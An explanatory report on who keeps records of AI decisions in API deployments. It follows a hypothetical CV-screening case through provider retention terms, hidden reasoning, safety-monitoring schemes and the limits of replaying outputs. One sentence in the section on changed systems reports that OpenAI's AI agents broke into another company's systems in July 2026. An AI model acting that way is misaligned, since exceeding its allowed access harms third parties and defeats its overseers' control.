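# Who keeps the records of AI decisions: model providers, deployers and the reconstruction of harmful outputs

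## The companies behind one AI decision and the records it leaves

Many products with AI features don't contain an AI model. The company behind the product sends text to another company that runs a model, then shows its customers the text it gets back. The two companies exchange text through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program call another, so this arrangement is called an API deployment. The evidence of what the system did is spread across several firms, and some of it is never stored. This matters mainly when an output harms someone who then asks how it came about. Answering that question requires the decision record, which is everything stored that bears on one AI output, including the inputs, the output itself, versions, settings, tool calls and human actions.

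*The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), which the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) wrote for lawyers choosing software, gives the example of a user who clicks "Summarize Document" in a PDF program. The program sends the document to a model provider such as OpenAI, then displays the summary it gets back. The user sees only the PDF program, but the document has been on another company's machines, under privacy terms that the software company negotiated and the user did not. The user doesn't choose the model either. The guide cites CoCounsel, a legal product whose maker publicly names both OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini as models behind it, so even a customer who reads the disclosure may not know which one answered a given question. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers avoids most of these problems because it controls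 the whole exchange.

### Three roles and a rejected candidate

An API deployment has three roles. The model provider runs the AI model and sells access to it. The application vendor builds and sells a product that uses that access. The deployer uses the product under its own authority, and is sometimes the same company as the vendor.

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool reads each job application, compares it with the employer's criteria and returns a score with a sentence or two of reasons. The vendor calls a model over an API, buying access directly from the model provider on standard terms. A candidate applies, the tool gives a low score, and a recruiter at the employer rejects the application the same day. Forty-five days later, the candidate complains that the rejection was discriminatory and asks what the tool did.

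The employer is the deployer here, and the company the candidate knows. It may never have dealt with the model provider, and it has no control over how long the provider keeps the text. Illinois ARDC points out that the vendor controls that setting, and the typical default of 30 days would have run out before the complaint arrived.

The EU AI Act divides these roles differently. Under *Article 3*, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (a broadly capable model that others build systems on), or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name. Both the model provider and the application vendor are providers in this sense, one of the model and the other of the screening tool. The vendor is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company whose system integrates an AI model. A rule requiring "the provider" to keep logs could therefore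 apply to either company, depending on whether it concerns the model or the system.

If the employer commissions a screening tool and puts it into service under its own name, it may be both provider and deployer, because the EU AI Act counts supply for a company's own use as putting a system into service. It is less clear how much control a company must have over outsourced development to count as a provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of these definitions, says the words "have an AI system developed" need careful interpretation on this point.

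### From the application form to the model and back

The candidate's CV is the first record, but it is only a small part of what the model reads. The vendor's application puts it in a prompt that begins with the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions on what to look for and how to score it. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response*, instructions labelled "system" or "developer" take precedence over the user's text, so a sentence the vendor wrote months ago may affect the score more than anything in the CV. The application may also search the employer's hiring criteria and copy the passages that look relevant into the prompt. The Act's definition of "input data" is broad enough to cover both the CV and those passages, but Article 3 has no separate term for the assembled prompt, which is the record an investigator would most want to see.

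The request also carries a model name and sampling settings. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and another, top_p, excludes the least likely tokens. These settings are a few numbers that take little space to store. A sample response from OpenAI includes them along with the model name and the time of creation, so a vendor that saves the whole response doesn't need to record them separately.

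Saving only the request is riskier because the request may not contain the whole conversation. OpenAI lets an application continue a stored conversation by sending its ID with the new message, and OpenAI's servers then add the earlier messages before the new one. A vendor's log of that request would include the ID but not the earlier messages, which are stored on OpenAI's servers.

Model names can also mislead. An application can request a model by a general name and get whichever version the name currently refers to. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for "o4-mini" returns a response labelled "o4-mini-2025-04-16". This is a snapshot, a fixed, dated version that customers can request by name until the provider retires it. The label in the response is therefore more useful for identifying the version than the name in the request, but it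 may not include a date. OpenAI's more recent sample response gives only the name "gpt-6.2-astra".

Once the request arrives, the model usually reasons through the problem before it answers, and customers cannot get this reasoning in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, they receive either a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. No setting returns the raw text. The response does include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the conversation continues, the application sends this copy back and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. A vendor can therefore have the complete reasoning in its own database without being able to read it.

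OpenAI does something similar. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers never receive the raw reasoning, and they receive a summary only if they ask for one in the request. They do learn how long the reasoning was, because it counts towards the bill. In OpenAI's sample, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for about 86 percent of the output without seeing it.

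If the task needs a tool, the model next returns a request, for example to look up a professional licence. The vendor's application performs the lookup and sends the result back to the model in another API call. One rejection can therefore involve several exchanges, and a log that keeps only the last one would miss an earlier lookup that went wrong. Other tools, such as web search, run on the provider's side, and the vendor has to ask for their details when it makes the call, before anyone has complained. OpenAI includes the sources of a web search, or the passages that a file search retrieved, only if the request lists them. The same applies to the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

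Filters check the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both. The vendor may run its own filters, and the model provider usually has some too. The vendor can often see very little of the provider's filtering. For example, OpenAI may mark a response as incomplete and give "content_filter" as the reason, and that label may be all that enters the vendor's log.

The answer then returns to the vendor's application, which rarely shows it unchanged. The screening tool might extract the score, apply a cut-off, shorten the reasons and put the candidate on a list headed "not recommended". The model provider sees none of these steps. If the cut-off was wrong, the candidate could end up on the wrong list even though the model's output was reasonable.

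The last record is of what the recruiter did. It matters whether the recruiter opened the CV, changed the score or simply clicked "reject", and a timestamp on the rejection would not show this. The tool can log these actions if the recruiter works inside it. If the recruiter exports the list to a spreadsheet and decides there, only the employer can know what happened.

### When a cloud company sits in between

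The vendor in the hiring example buys directly from the model provider. Other vendors buy through a cloud company, which makes it hard to generalize about who sees the text.

Microsoft Foundry offers models under two arrangements, which differ in who operates the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. For record-keeping, Microsoft is therefore the model provider, and a candidate who asked OpenAI for records would be asking the wrong company. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers pay Microsoft for Claude, but Anthropic operates the model, on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. When the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, Anthropic stores any retained prompts and outputs there but keeps safety-filter scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems.

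Each of these calls produces two ID numbers, one for each company's systems, and Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they want a request traced. The customer can also give its copy of the model any name, so a vendor's log might show that "my-claude-deployment" scored the candidate, and someone would have to find out which model that was.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model into accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, so the maker sees no prompts, outputs or logs. By June 2026 there was an exception for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted either model to switch on a mode in which AWS shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS kept the data to itself. Anthropic could therefore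 receive only part of the record of a single task. If a safety filter declined a request to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, AWS did not share the answer with Anthropic.

Two months later, at least one version of the terms was different. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the August 2026 edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, states that retained text stays with AWS and is not shared with model makers. A vendor using Bedrock would do well to save its retention setting and the terms in force with each decision. Otherwise it may not be able to determine later which companies received the candidate's CV.

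### Who can capture what

The table shows which records each party can capture in the direct arrangement, with no cloud company in between. It does not show whether they actually do so.

| Record | Deployer (employer) | Application vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Yes, if applications pass through its own systems | Yes | Only what the vendor puts in the prompt |
| System prompt | Only if the vendor discloses it | Yes | Yes |
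| Retrieved documents | The originals, if they are its own | The passages its application selects; for the provider's search tool, only on request | The passages that reach the model |
| Model version | Only if the vendor discloses it | The name in the request and the name in the response | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Only if the vendor discloses them | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | No | A summary or an encrypted copy, depending on the settings | Yes, in full |
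| Filter results | No | Its own filters; a flag from the provider's | Its own filters, including scores |
| Tool calls | Only for tools on its own systems | Yes for its own tools; partly for the provider's | The calls, and the results that return to the model |
| Model output before changes | Only if the vendor passes it on | Yes | Yes |
| Post-processing | The end result | Yes | No |
| Human's final action | Yes | Only inside its own product | No |

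The vendor holds the most records. The deployer has to answer the candidate first, but it has the fewest records of what happened between the CV and the score. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that no single actor has a complete view of such a system. They credit the model provider mainly with model cards, evaluation reports and risk disclosures, all of which describe a model in general. That seems too little for an API deployment, where every prompt and answer passes through the provider's machines.

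Some of the information an investigator needs is never sent through the API. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live, which prompt template it used, who approved the release and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many deployments, they write, these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. The case is hypothetical and they don't measure how common the problem is, but it could easily arise in the hiring example. If the vendor rewrote its system prompt on day 20 and kept no copy of the old one, it could not produce the prompt used to score the candidate when asked on day 45.

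### Recover, replay, explain

There are three grades of reconstruction. Recovering an output means finding what the system said, which requires a content log, a stored copy of the prompts and responses. Metadata such as times, token counts and account numbers can prove that the vendor's account called the model on the morning of the rejection and received 300 tokens back, but it can't show the text of the response.

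Replaying an output means generating it again. To do this, the vendor needs the whole prompt, including the retrieved passages and tool results. It also needs the same settings and the same model snapshot, which the model provider must still offer. Even then the output may differ, if only because the model samples its tokens at random. A replay is also hard to interpret without the original output to compare it with.

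Explaining an output means showing why the system produced it, which is what the candidate is asking. Records help less with this than one might hope. If the tool wrote "limited relevant experience", that phrase is also model output and may not describe what drove the score. A reasoning summary is even less direct evidence, at least at Anthropic, where a second model writes it. Ojewale and colleagues argue for much better record-keeping but concede that audit trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". A good log could show whether the tool gave the candidate 41 points or 71 without showing whether the candidate's age affected the score.

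## What each party stores, and for how long

The model provider usually stores text for up to 30 days, and that period had already passed when the rejected candidate complained. But some API features store text until the customer deletes it, and under some contracts the provider stores no text once it has sent the answer.

### OpenAI's logs and application state

OpenAI stores customers' text in an abuse-monitoring log, to detect violations of its usage rules, and as "application state", to make certain features work, such as conversations that continue from one request to the next. Under the terms OpenAI had published by 6 November 2026, the abuse-monitoring log can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI deletes the log within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep it longer, or a longer period is reasonably necessary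 to protect its services or a third party from harm.

How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the endpoint, the part of the API that the vendor's software calls. The Responses endpoint stores each response for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. This is easy to miss because OpenAI's summary table lists "None, see below for exceptions" for that endpoint, and one of the exceptions is the default setting. OpenAI keeps conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs until the customer deletes them. It could therefore hold very different records for two vendors 45 days after they sent the same CV to the same model.

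A vendor can ask OpenAI to keep less, subject to approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes prompts and responses from the abuse-monitoring log but doesn't affect application state, so if the vendor uses the Responses endpoint with its default storage setting, OpenAI still keeps the text for at least 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) also excludes the text from the log, and it forces the storage setting to "off" even if a request turns it on. But a vendor with ZDR can still leave CVs on OpenAI's servers by uploading them as files, because that feature can't work without storage. Under either arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

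OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw both arrangements from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then use Private Retention, which keeps text in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep and read text that its classifiers flag, under Safety Retention. The table also includes Private Safety Processing, a newer option that runs automated checks on text in the customer's own storage.

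| Arrangement with OpenAI | Text in the abuse-monitoring log | Text in application state |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, for up to 30 days | Depends on endpoint and settings |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No, apart from flagged images | Depends on endpoint and settings |
| ZDR | No, apart from flagged images | None on eligible endpoints |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | No, apart from flagged images | None on eligible endpoints |
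| Private Retention | Yes, encrypted | Depends on endpoint |
| Safety Retention | Only what classifiers flag | Depends on the customer's existing arrangement |

OpenAI keeps no content log under its two zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements if the vendor uses only eligible endpoints. The only other arrangement that can have this result is Modified Abuse Monitoring, but the vendor has to switch off storage itself and avoid the features that need it.

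A vendor that wants OpenAI to store its text in Europe must have ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring, Private Retention or Safety Retention. Three of these four arrangements can leave a copy with OpenAI, though a European employer could easily take "European data residency" to mean that OpenAI keeps none. Residency applies only to content. OpenAI may store account data and usage statistics elsewhere, so the text of a call and the proof that the call took place could be on different continents.

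### Anthropic's default and its exceptions

Anthropic has described its default for storing API data in two ways. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as of 8 June 2026, commits the company to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its *API and data retention*, as of 25 November, says the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models.

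The 30-day version is probably the one to plan around. The November page labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for some models, it told customers without ZDR in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that nothing would change for them, which makes sense only if it was already keeping their text for about that long. A vendor without ZDR should therefore assume that Anthropic may hold a CV for 30 days, but shouldn't count on the CV still being there on day 29, because 30 days is a maximum.

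Anthropic keeps some text for much longer. If its automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with ZDR. Under the June policy, it may keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. This longer retention is unlikely to help the candidate, because the classifiers look for violations of Anthropic's usage policy. A low candidate's score with the comment "limited relevant experience" doesn't look like a violation, even if it was discriminatory.

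Under ZDR, Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after it returns the answer. A vendor can lose this protection without noticing, because the API accepts requests for features that ZDR does not cover. For example, if the screening tool submits the day's applications overnight as a batch, Anthropic keeps the batch for 29 days. If the vendor uses Claude Managed Agents, a service for running longer tasks, the transcript normally stays until the vendor deletes it. ZDR also excludes the Console, Anthropic's website for developers, so an engineer who tests a new prompt there with a real CV may leave a copy on Anthropic's systems. A vendor that opens a second organization account has to request ZDR separately for it.

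Because of these exceptions, having ZDR doesn't guarantee that the provider holds nothing. The employer would also have to ask which features the tool used and which account made the call.

### Who holds the text when a cloud company sells the model

When a vendor buys Claude through a cloud company, the company that bills the vendor may not be the one that holds the text. Anthropic's November terms group these purchase routes by which company is the "data processor", the data-protection term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. The table also includes OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry.

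| How the vendor buys the model | Who handles the text |
|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, sometimes on Microsoft's infrastructure |
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft |

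Amazon and Google each sell Claude in two ways under similar names. A vendor that tells the employer "we use Claude on AWS" therefore hasn't said whether Amazon or Anthropic has the candidate's CV, or whose retention terms apply. Anthropic's terms apply where it is the processor. It refers customers on Bedrock and on the Google-managed service to the cloud company's terms.

Anthropic's most capable models are a partial exception, because the 30-day retention requirement applies wherever a customer buys them. Anthropic says the retained text stays with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Under AWS's June terms for Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic could still receive a copy, so who holds the records also depends on when the decision was made.

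On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, the account unit through which Microsoft bills them. A vendor with zero data retention (ZDR) needs a second subscription, in which Anthropic keeps text, to use the models that require retention. Unless the vendor logs which subscription it used, nobody could tell later which retention rule applied to the candidate.

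### How custody of the text changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its Covered Models, which are models whose capabilities it thinks call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by late November, in two families called Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's reason for the requirement was that automated systems can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests, which they cannot do if the company discards the text after each one.

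Under the rule, customers who had relied on ZDR could either turn on retention for one workspace (a separately configured part of their account) and keep ZDR in the others, or go without the new models. The API rejected requests to Claude Fable 5 from any workspace without retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter.

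Other Claude models kept their existing terms. A screening tool that scores CVs may well run on one of these cheaper models, and if so, the June rule would have added nothing to the candidate's record.

Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's automated systems check them for patterns across related requests. If the systems raise an alert, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it with its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the text, for instance to appeal against an account restriction.

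During the preview, only early customers had the system, and OpenAI planned to start rolling it out more widely in September. By 6 November, OpenAI listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its retention options and referred customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper. The system had therefore moved beyond the preview, although the terms don't show how many customers use it.

OpenAI had also planned a version for customers who did not want to run their own storage. OpenAI would hold the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controlled, and its staff would have no copy of the keys. The Private Retention option in the November terms resembles this plan, but OpenAI promises that its staff will not review the text "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that it could decrypt the text if it had to. If a candidate goes to court, this could determine whether OpenAI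 can produce a readable record. OpenAI may also keep only part of the text. It describes retaining flagged content and a sample of requests for its Decisions endpoint, which it says follows the same policy as Responses.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the text in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any alerts to the customer, so no one at Anthropic needs to read the text. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a vendor that chose only the keys could truthfully say it uses EFS while Anthropic still stores the text.

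*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EFS became available as a public beta on 23 November. When the system finds a risk, it creates a "Safety Case", and the customer's security team reviews the relevant transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, Amazon and Google run the checks, and the text never leaves their systems. EFS was not yet available to Microsoft Foundry customers in late November.

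In Anthropic's November API terms, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were listed as unavailable under ZDR "unless expressly authorized by Anthropic". One authorized exception is Anthropic's September promise to offer eligible customers ZDR on both models until EFS was ready. By 24 November, Anthropic had explained that eligible customers can use ZDR with the Fable models, including the newer Fable 5.2, for a limited time while they move to EFS. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception.

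The exception covers customers' "own internal business applications". An employer that built its own screening tool might qualify. The vendor in the hiring example probably would not, because it sells its tool to other companies. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to offer ZDR to their business customers, but only on terms it has agreed with the product's maker. Most vendors of this kind that wanted a Fable model would realistically have to choose between 30-day retention and EFS.

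Private Safety Processing and EFS both put text into storage that "the customer" controls, and in the hiring example the customer is the vendor. The employer and the candidate can access the text only if the vendor lets them. The vendor can also edit or delete it, which is one reason for the interest in signed logs. It is unclear how long the vendor must keep the text. The Stack reported in September that customers would apply their own retention policies, but Anthropic's systems need some period of traffic to analyse, and the announcement did not give its length.

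Neither system is designed to help someone reconstruct a decision. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Private Safety Processing is meant to detect misuse while protecting privacy. He says it is not a forensic record and that OpenAI has never presented it as one. In his view, ZDR doesn't reduce the work of investigating, but shifts it to the customer. That seems right, and it applies to EFS as well. Both systems do at least give the vendor a reason to set up storage for prompts and responses, and the vendor could use that storage for other purposes if it kept the data long enough.

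### What vendors and deployers keep for themselves

If the customer has to investigate, the outcome depends on what the customer has logged. Much less is public about customers' logging than about providers' retention terms. Providers publish their terms because customers choose between providers, whereas a customer's logging is mostly an internal engineering matter.

The announcement of EFS offers some indirect evidence, because Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and published comments from many of them. Stripe, a payments company, plans to keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment, and Wells Fargo describes logs in an environment it manages, under its own keys. Large regulated companies evidently want to hold the text and have somewhere to put it, but this is weak evidence about a small company that sells hiring software. Anthropic also selected the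 comments, and they mostly concern where the text will be, with little about which other parts of the decision the companies record.

A vendor can also lose its only log by accident. Suppose the screening tool relies on OpenAI's stored responses and the vendor keeps no copy. If a privacy-conscious employer persuades the vendor to adopt ZDR, OpenAI turns storage off for all later requests. The tool might go on producing scores with no record of the text anywhere. To avoid this, the vendor would have to save prompts and responses to its own database from the day ZDR took effect.

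Some vendors send their logs to another company. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports traces, which are step-by-step records of what the software did, to a monitoring service that the customer chooses. The monitoring company then holds the data under its own retention and access rules. The best record of the candidate's score might therefore be at a company that neither the employer nor the candidate has heard of.

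How long a record is kept can depend more on the product a recruiter uses than on the model behind it. Suppose the recruiter skips the screening tool and opens the CV in Cowork, an Anthropic app that runs on the user's machine. Anthropic stores transcripts of such sessions for six years by default if the transcripts are accessible through its Compliance API, a service for overseeing how staff use Claude. An informal chat about a candidate could therefore outlast the official screening record by years. An employer can set a different period, and the service does not capture sessions under ZDR.

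Even if a vendor saves every prompt and response for EFS, its records will lack the cut-off, the approval of the system prompt and the recruiter's actions. Records of retention settings are also likely to have gaps. The settings can differ between workspaces and subscriptions, and a vendor may change them without recording when. These gaps follow from the path the data takes, but how common they are in practice is an open question.

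### The candidate's record from day 1 to day 183

The table below applies these terms to the hiring example, assuming that the tool scored the candidate on day 1, no safety system flagged the exchange, and no court has ordered anyone to stop deleting data. The OpenAI rows are for the Responses endpoint with storage left on, unless stated otherwise. "Nothing" means no prompt or response text, though a provider may still have metadata such as billing records. Day 183 is about six months after the decision, the minimum time the EU AI Act requires certain logs to be kept.

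| Arrangement | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Text in the abuse-monitoring log and application state | Log may remain; stored response remains | Log normally deleted; stored response not guaranteed | Log normally deleted; stored response not guaranteed |
| OpenAI, stored conversation | Text | Text | Text, unless the vendor deletes it | Text, unless the vendor deletes it |
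| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Stored response | Stored response | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted text, possibly only for a sample of requests | May remain | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Anthropic, standard terms | Text | May remain | Deleted | Deleted |
| Anthropic, Covered Model | Text | Text | Deleted | Deleted |
| ZDR with either company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
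| Private Safety Processing or EFS, with customer-held storage | Text in the vendor's storage | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |
| Vendor's own log, under any arrangement | Whatever the vendor chose to save | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |

The table has no separate row for Safety Retention because OpenAI treats text that its classifiers haven't flagged the same way it did under the customer's previous arrangement. For a Covered Model on Bedrock or the Google-managed service, Amazon or Google stores the text for the same 30 days.

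If the candidate had complained on day 20, the provider might still have had the text under most of these arrangements. The employer would then have had ten days to contact the vendor, and the vendor would have had to work out which endpoint, workspace and cloud service had handled the application. By day 45, the text survives only if the vendor saved it or used a feature that stores it for longer.

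## What can be recovered, replayed or explained afterwards

Suppose the vendor did save the exchange, and one of its engineers finds it in its database on day 45. The candidate can now learn what the tool wrote. Reproducing the score is harder, and explaining why it was low is harder still, because both depend on things that only the model provider has.

### Recovering the output

A content log helps only if someone can find the right entry. The employer knows the candidate by name, the vendor may file the exchange under an application number, and the model provider files it under the vendor's account and a request ID. If the vendor didn't save the request ID with the application number, the provider would have to search all the vendor's traffic for one CV, assuming it still had the text.

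The vendor still can't read the model's full reasoning. If it used Claude and saved the encrypted copy of the reasoning, that copy could be the last surviving record by day 45. Its value as evidence would depend on whether Anthropic still has the key and is willing, or ordered, to decrypt it.

A recovered output is direct evidence of what the system produced at the time, whereas a replay is run later, on a system that may have changed, and can only suggest what the original output might have been.

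### Why the same request can give a different answer

To replay the score, the vendor sends the saved prompt again with the same settings and model name. Sampling is the obvious obstacle. If the model gives "limited" a probability of 60 percent and "some" 30 percent as the next word of its comment, a replay may well pick a different word from the original, and that word changes the probabilities of everything after it. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the temperature set to zero, the model makes no random draw and always takes the most probable token.

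Two identical requests often give different answers because of rounding, even at temperature zero, where the answers should in principle be the same. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. The rounding differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token ranks highest when two are almost equally probable.

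The order of the additions depends on other customers' requests. A provider's server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't choose which batch their request lands in. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this variation in language models is mostly not caused by parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, as was commonly thought. The candidate's score could therefore depend slightly on how busy the provider was that morning. The vendor can't log the batch size, because it never learns it.

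The lab measured the effect on a Qwen3 model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

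A provider may not need to accept that overhead on every request. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42, which generates text, checks it, and goes back if the check fails. It does this only for requests that need to be reproducible, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. The paper calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem". A provider could in principle sell reproducible runs for hiring decisions and ordinary ones for everything else.

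*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a seed controls the random draws but doesn't remove rounding differences in the underlying numbers, which need a fix in the provider's serving software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, over thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, the outputs still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

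Rare divergences add up over a long answer. Suppose each token has a 0.1 percent chance of differing from the original, an illustrative rate that nobody has measured for a screening tool. A 500-token answer would then differ somewhere with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. For a 50-token comment on a candidate, the chance is about 5 percent, but the hidden reasoning counts too. An output of 1,186 tokens, like the one in OpenAI's sample response, would differ about 69 percent of the time, and most of those differences would begin in reasoning that the customer can't read.

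The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk, but in real models the risk is concentrated at the few points where two continuations are nearly tied. At a steady 0.1 percent, about 97 of the 1,000 Feynman answers should have diverged within the first 102 tokens, and none did. A replay could easily change the candidate's score if it was one of those points, but otherwise hundreds of replays might produce the same score.

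*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can affect the accuracy of a model's answers as well as their wording. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows.

The serving software can matter even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models at temperature zero on the same hardware, one request at a time, and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates text with it. One model's score on a set of maths problems ranged from 61.87 to 78.47 percent depending on the engine. Ollama, the lowest-scoring engine, gave a different answer from the reference software on more than 360 of the 1,319 problems. Some of the variation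 came from default settings that a user could correct, and some from rounding.

These were fairly small models, and Ollama did much worse than the other engines, so a software update at a large provider would probably cause smaller shifts. When Pape and colleagues kept the engine the same, most engines produced identical scores on the maths and science tests with all twelve seeds. Someone who controls the whole machine can therefore get a good replay, but an API customer doesn't have that control.

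### When the original system has changed

On day 45, the snapshot that scored the candidate will probably still be available, but if the complaint turns into a lawsuit, the provider may have retired it by the time an expert wants to run it. The vendor has no copy, because API customers never receive the model. The provider may still have the weights in storage, but it would have to agree to load them again.

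Even a model's developer can be unable to query it after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Afterwards, neither the outside evaluator METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the main model involved, according to METR's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

Requesting a retired snapshot at least produces an error message. If the vendor requested the model by a general name, that name may now refer to a newer snapshot, and the replay will then use the wrong model without producing an error.

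Providers can also change how they serve a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months, requesting a single token from each every hour and looking for shifts in its probabilities. It flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints belonging to 7 of the 10 providers. Some may be false alarms, because the study had no list of true changes to check against. Others may reflect new hardware or software rather than a new model, but either kind of change can alter the output of a replay.

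That method only works if the API reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, which needs only the output text. It finds prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two tokens, resends them at intervals, and checks whether the frequency of each token has changed. It costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next best methods that work from text alone. A vendor that ran this check every day would at least know whether the endpoint had changed between day 1 and day 45. The method can't detect changes made before the first check.

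Sometimes the original answer came from a different model than the one the vendor requested. Under AWS's terms for Claude Fable 5, for instance, Opus 4.8 could answer a request that a safety filter had declined. A vendor's own software may also switch to a second model when the first is overloaded. Unless the log records which model answered, the vendor could unknowingly replay the request on the wrong one.

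The retrieved passages can change too. If the employer revised its hiring criteria on day 30, the tool's search now returns the new text. A document ID in the log is no use once someone has overwritten the document, so the vendor has to save the passages themselves, or preferably the whole assembled prompt. The problem is worse with web pages, because neither the vendor nor the employer controls them.

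Hidden reasoning makes a failed replay hard to diagnose. If the original score was 41 and the replay gives 55, the two runs may have diverged during the reasoning, but the vendor can compare only the lengths of the two reasoning texts and any summaries it saved, not the texts themselves.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

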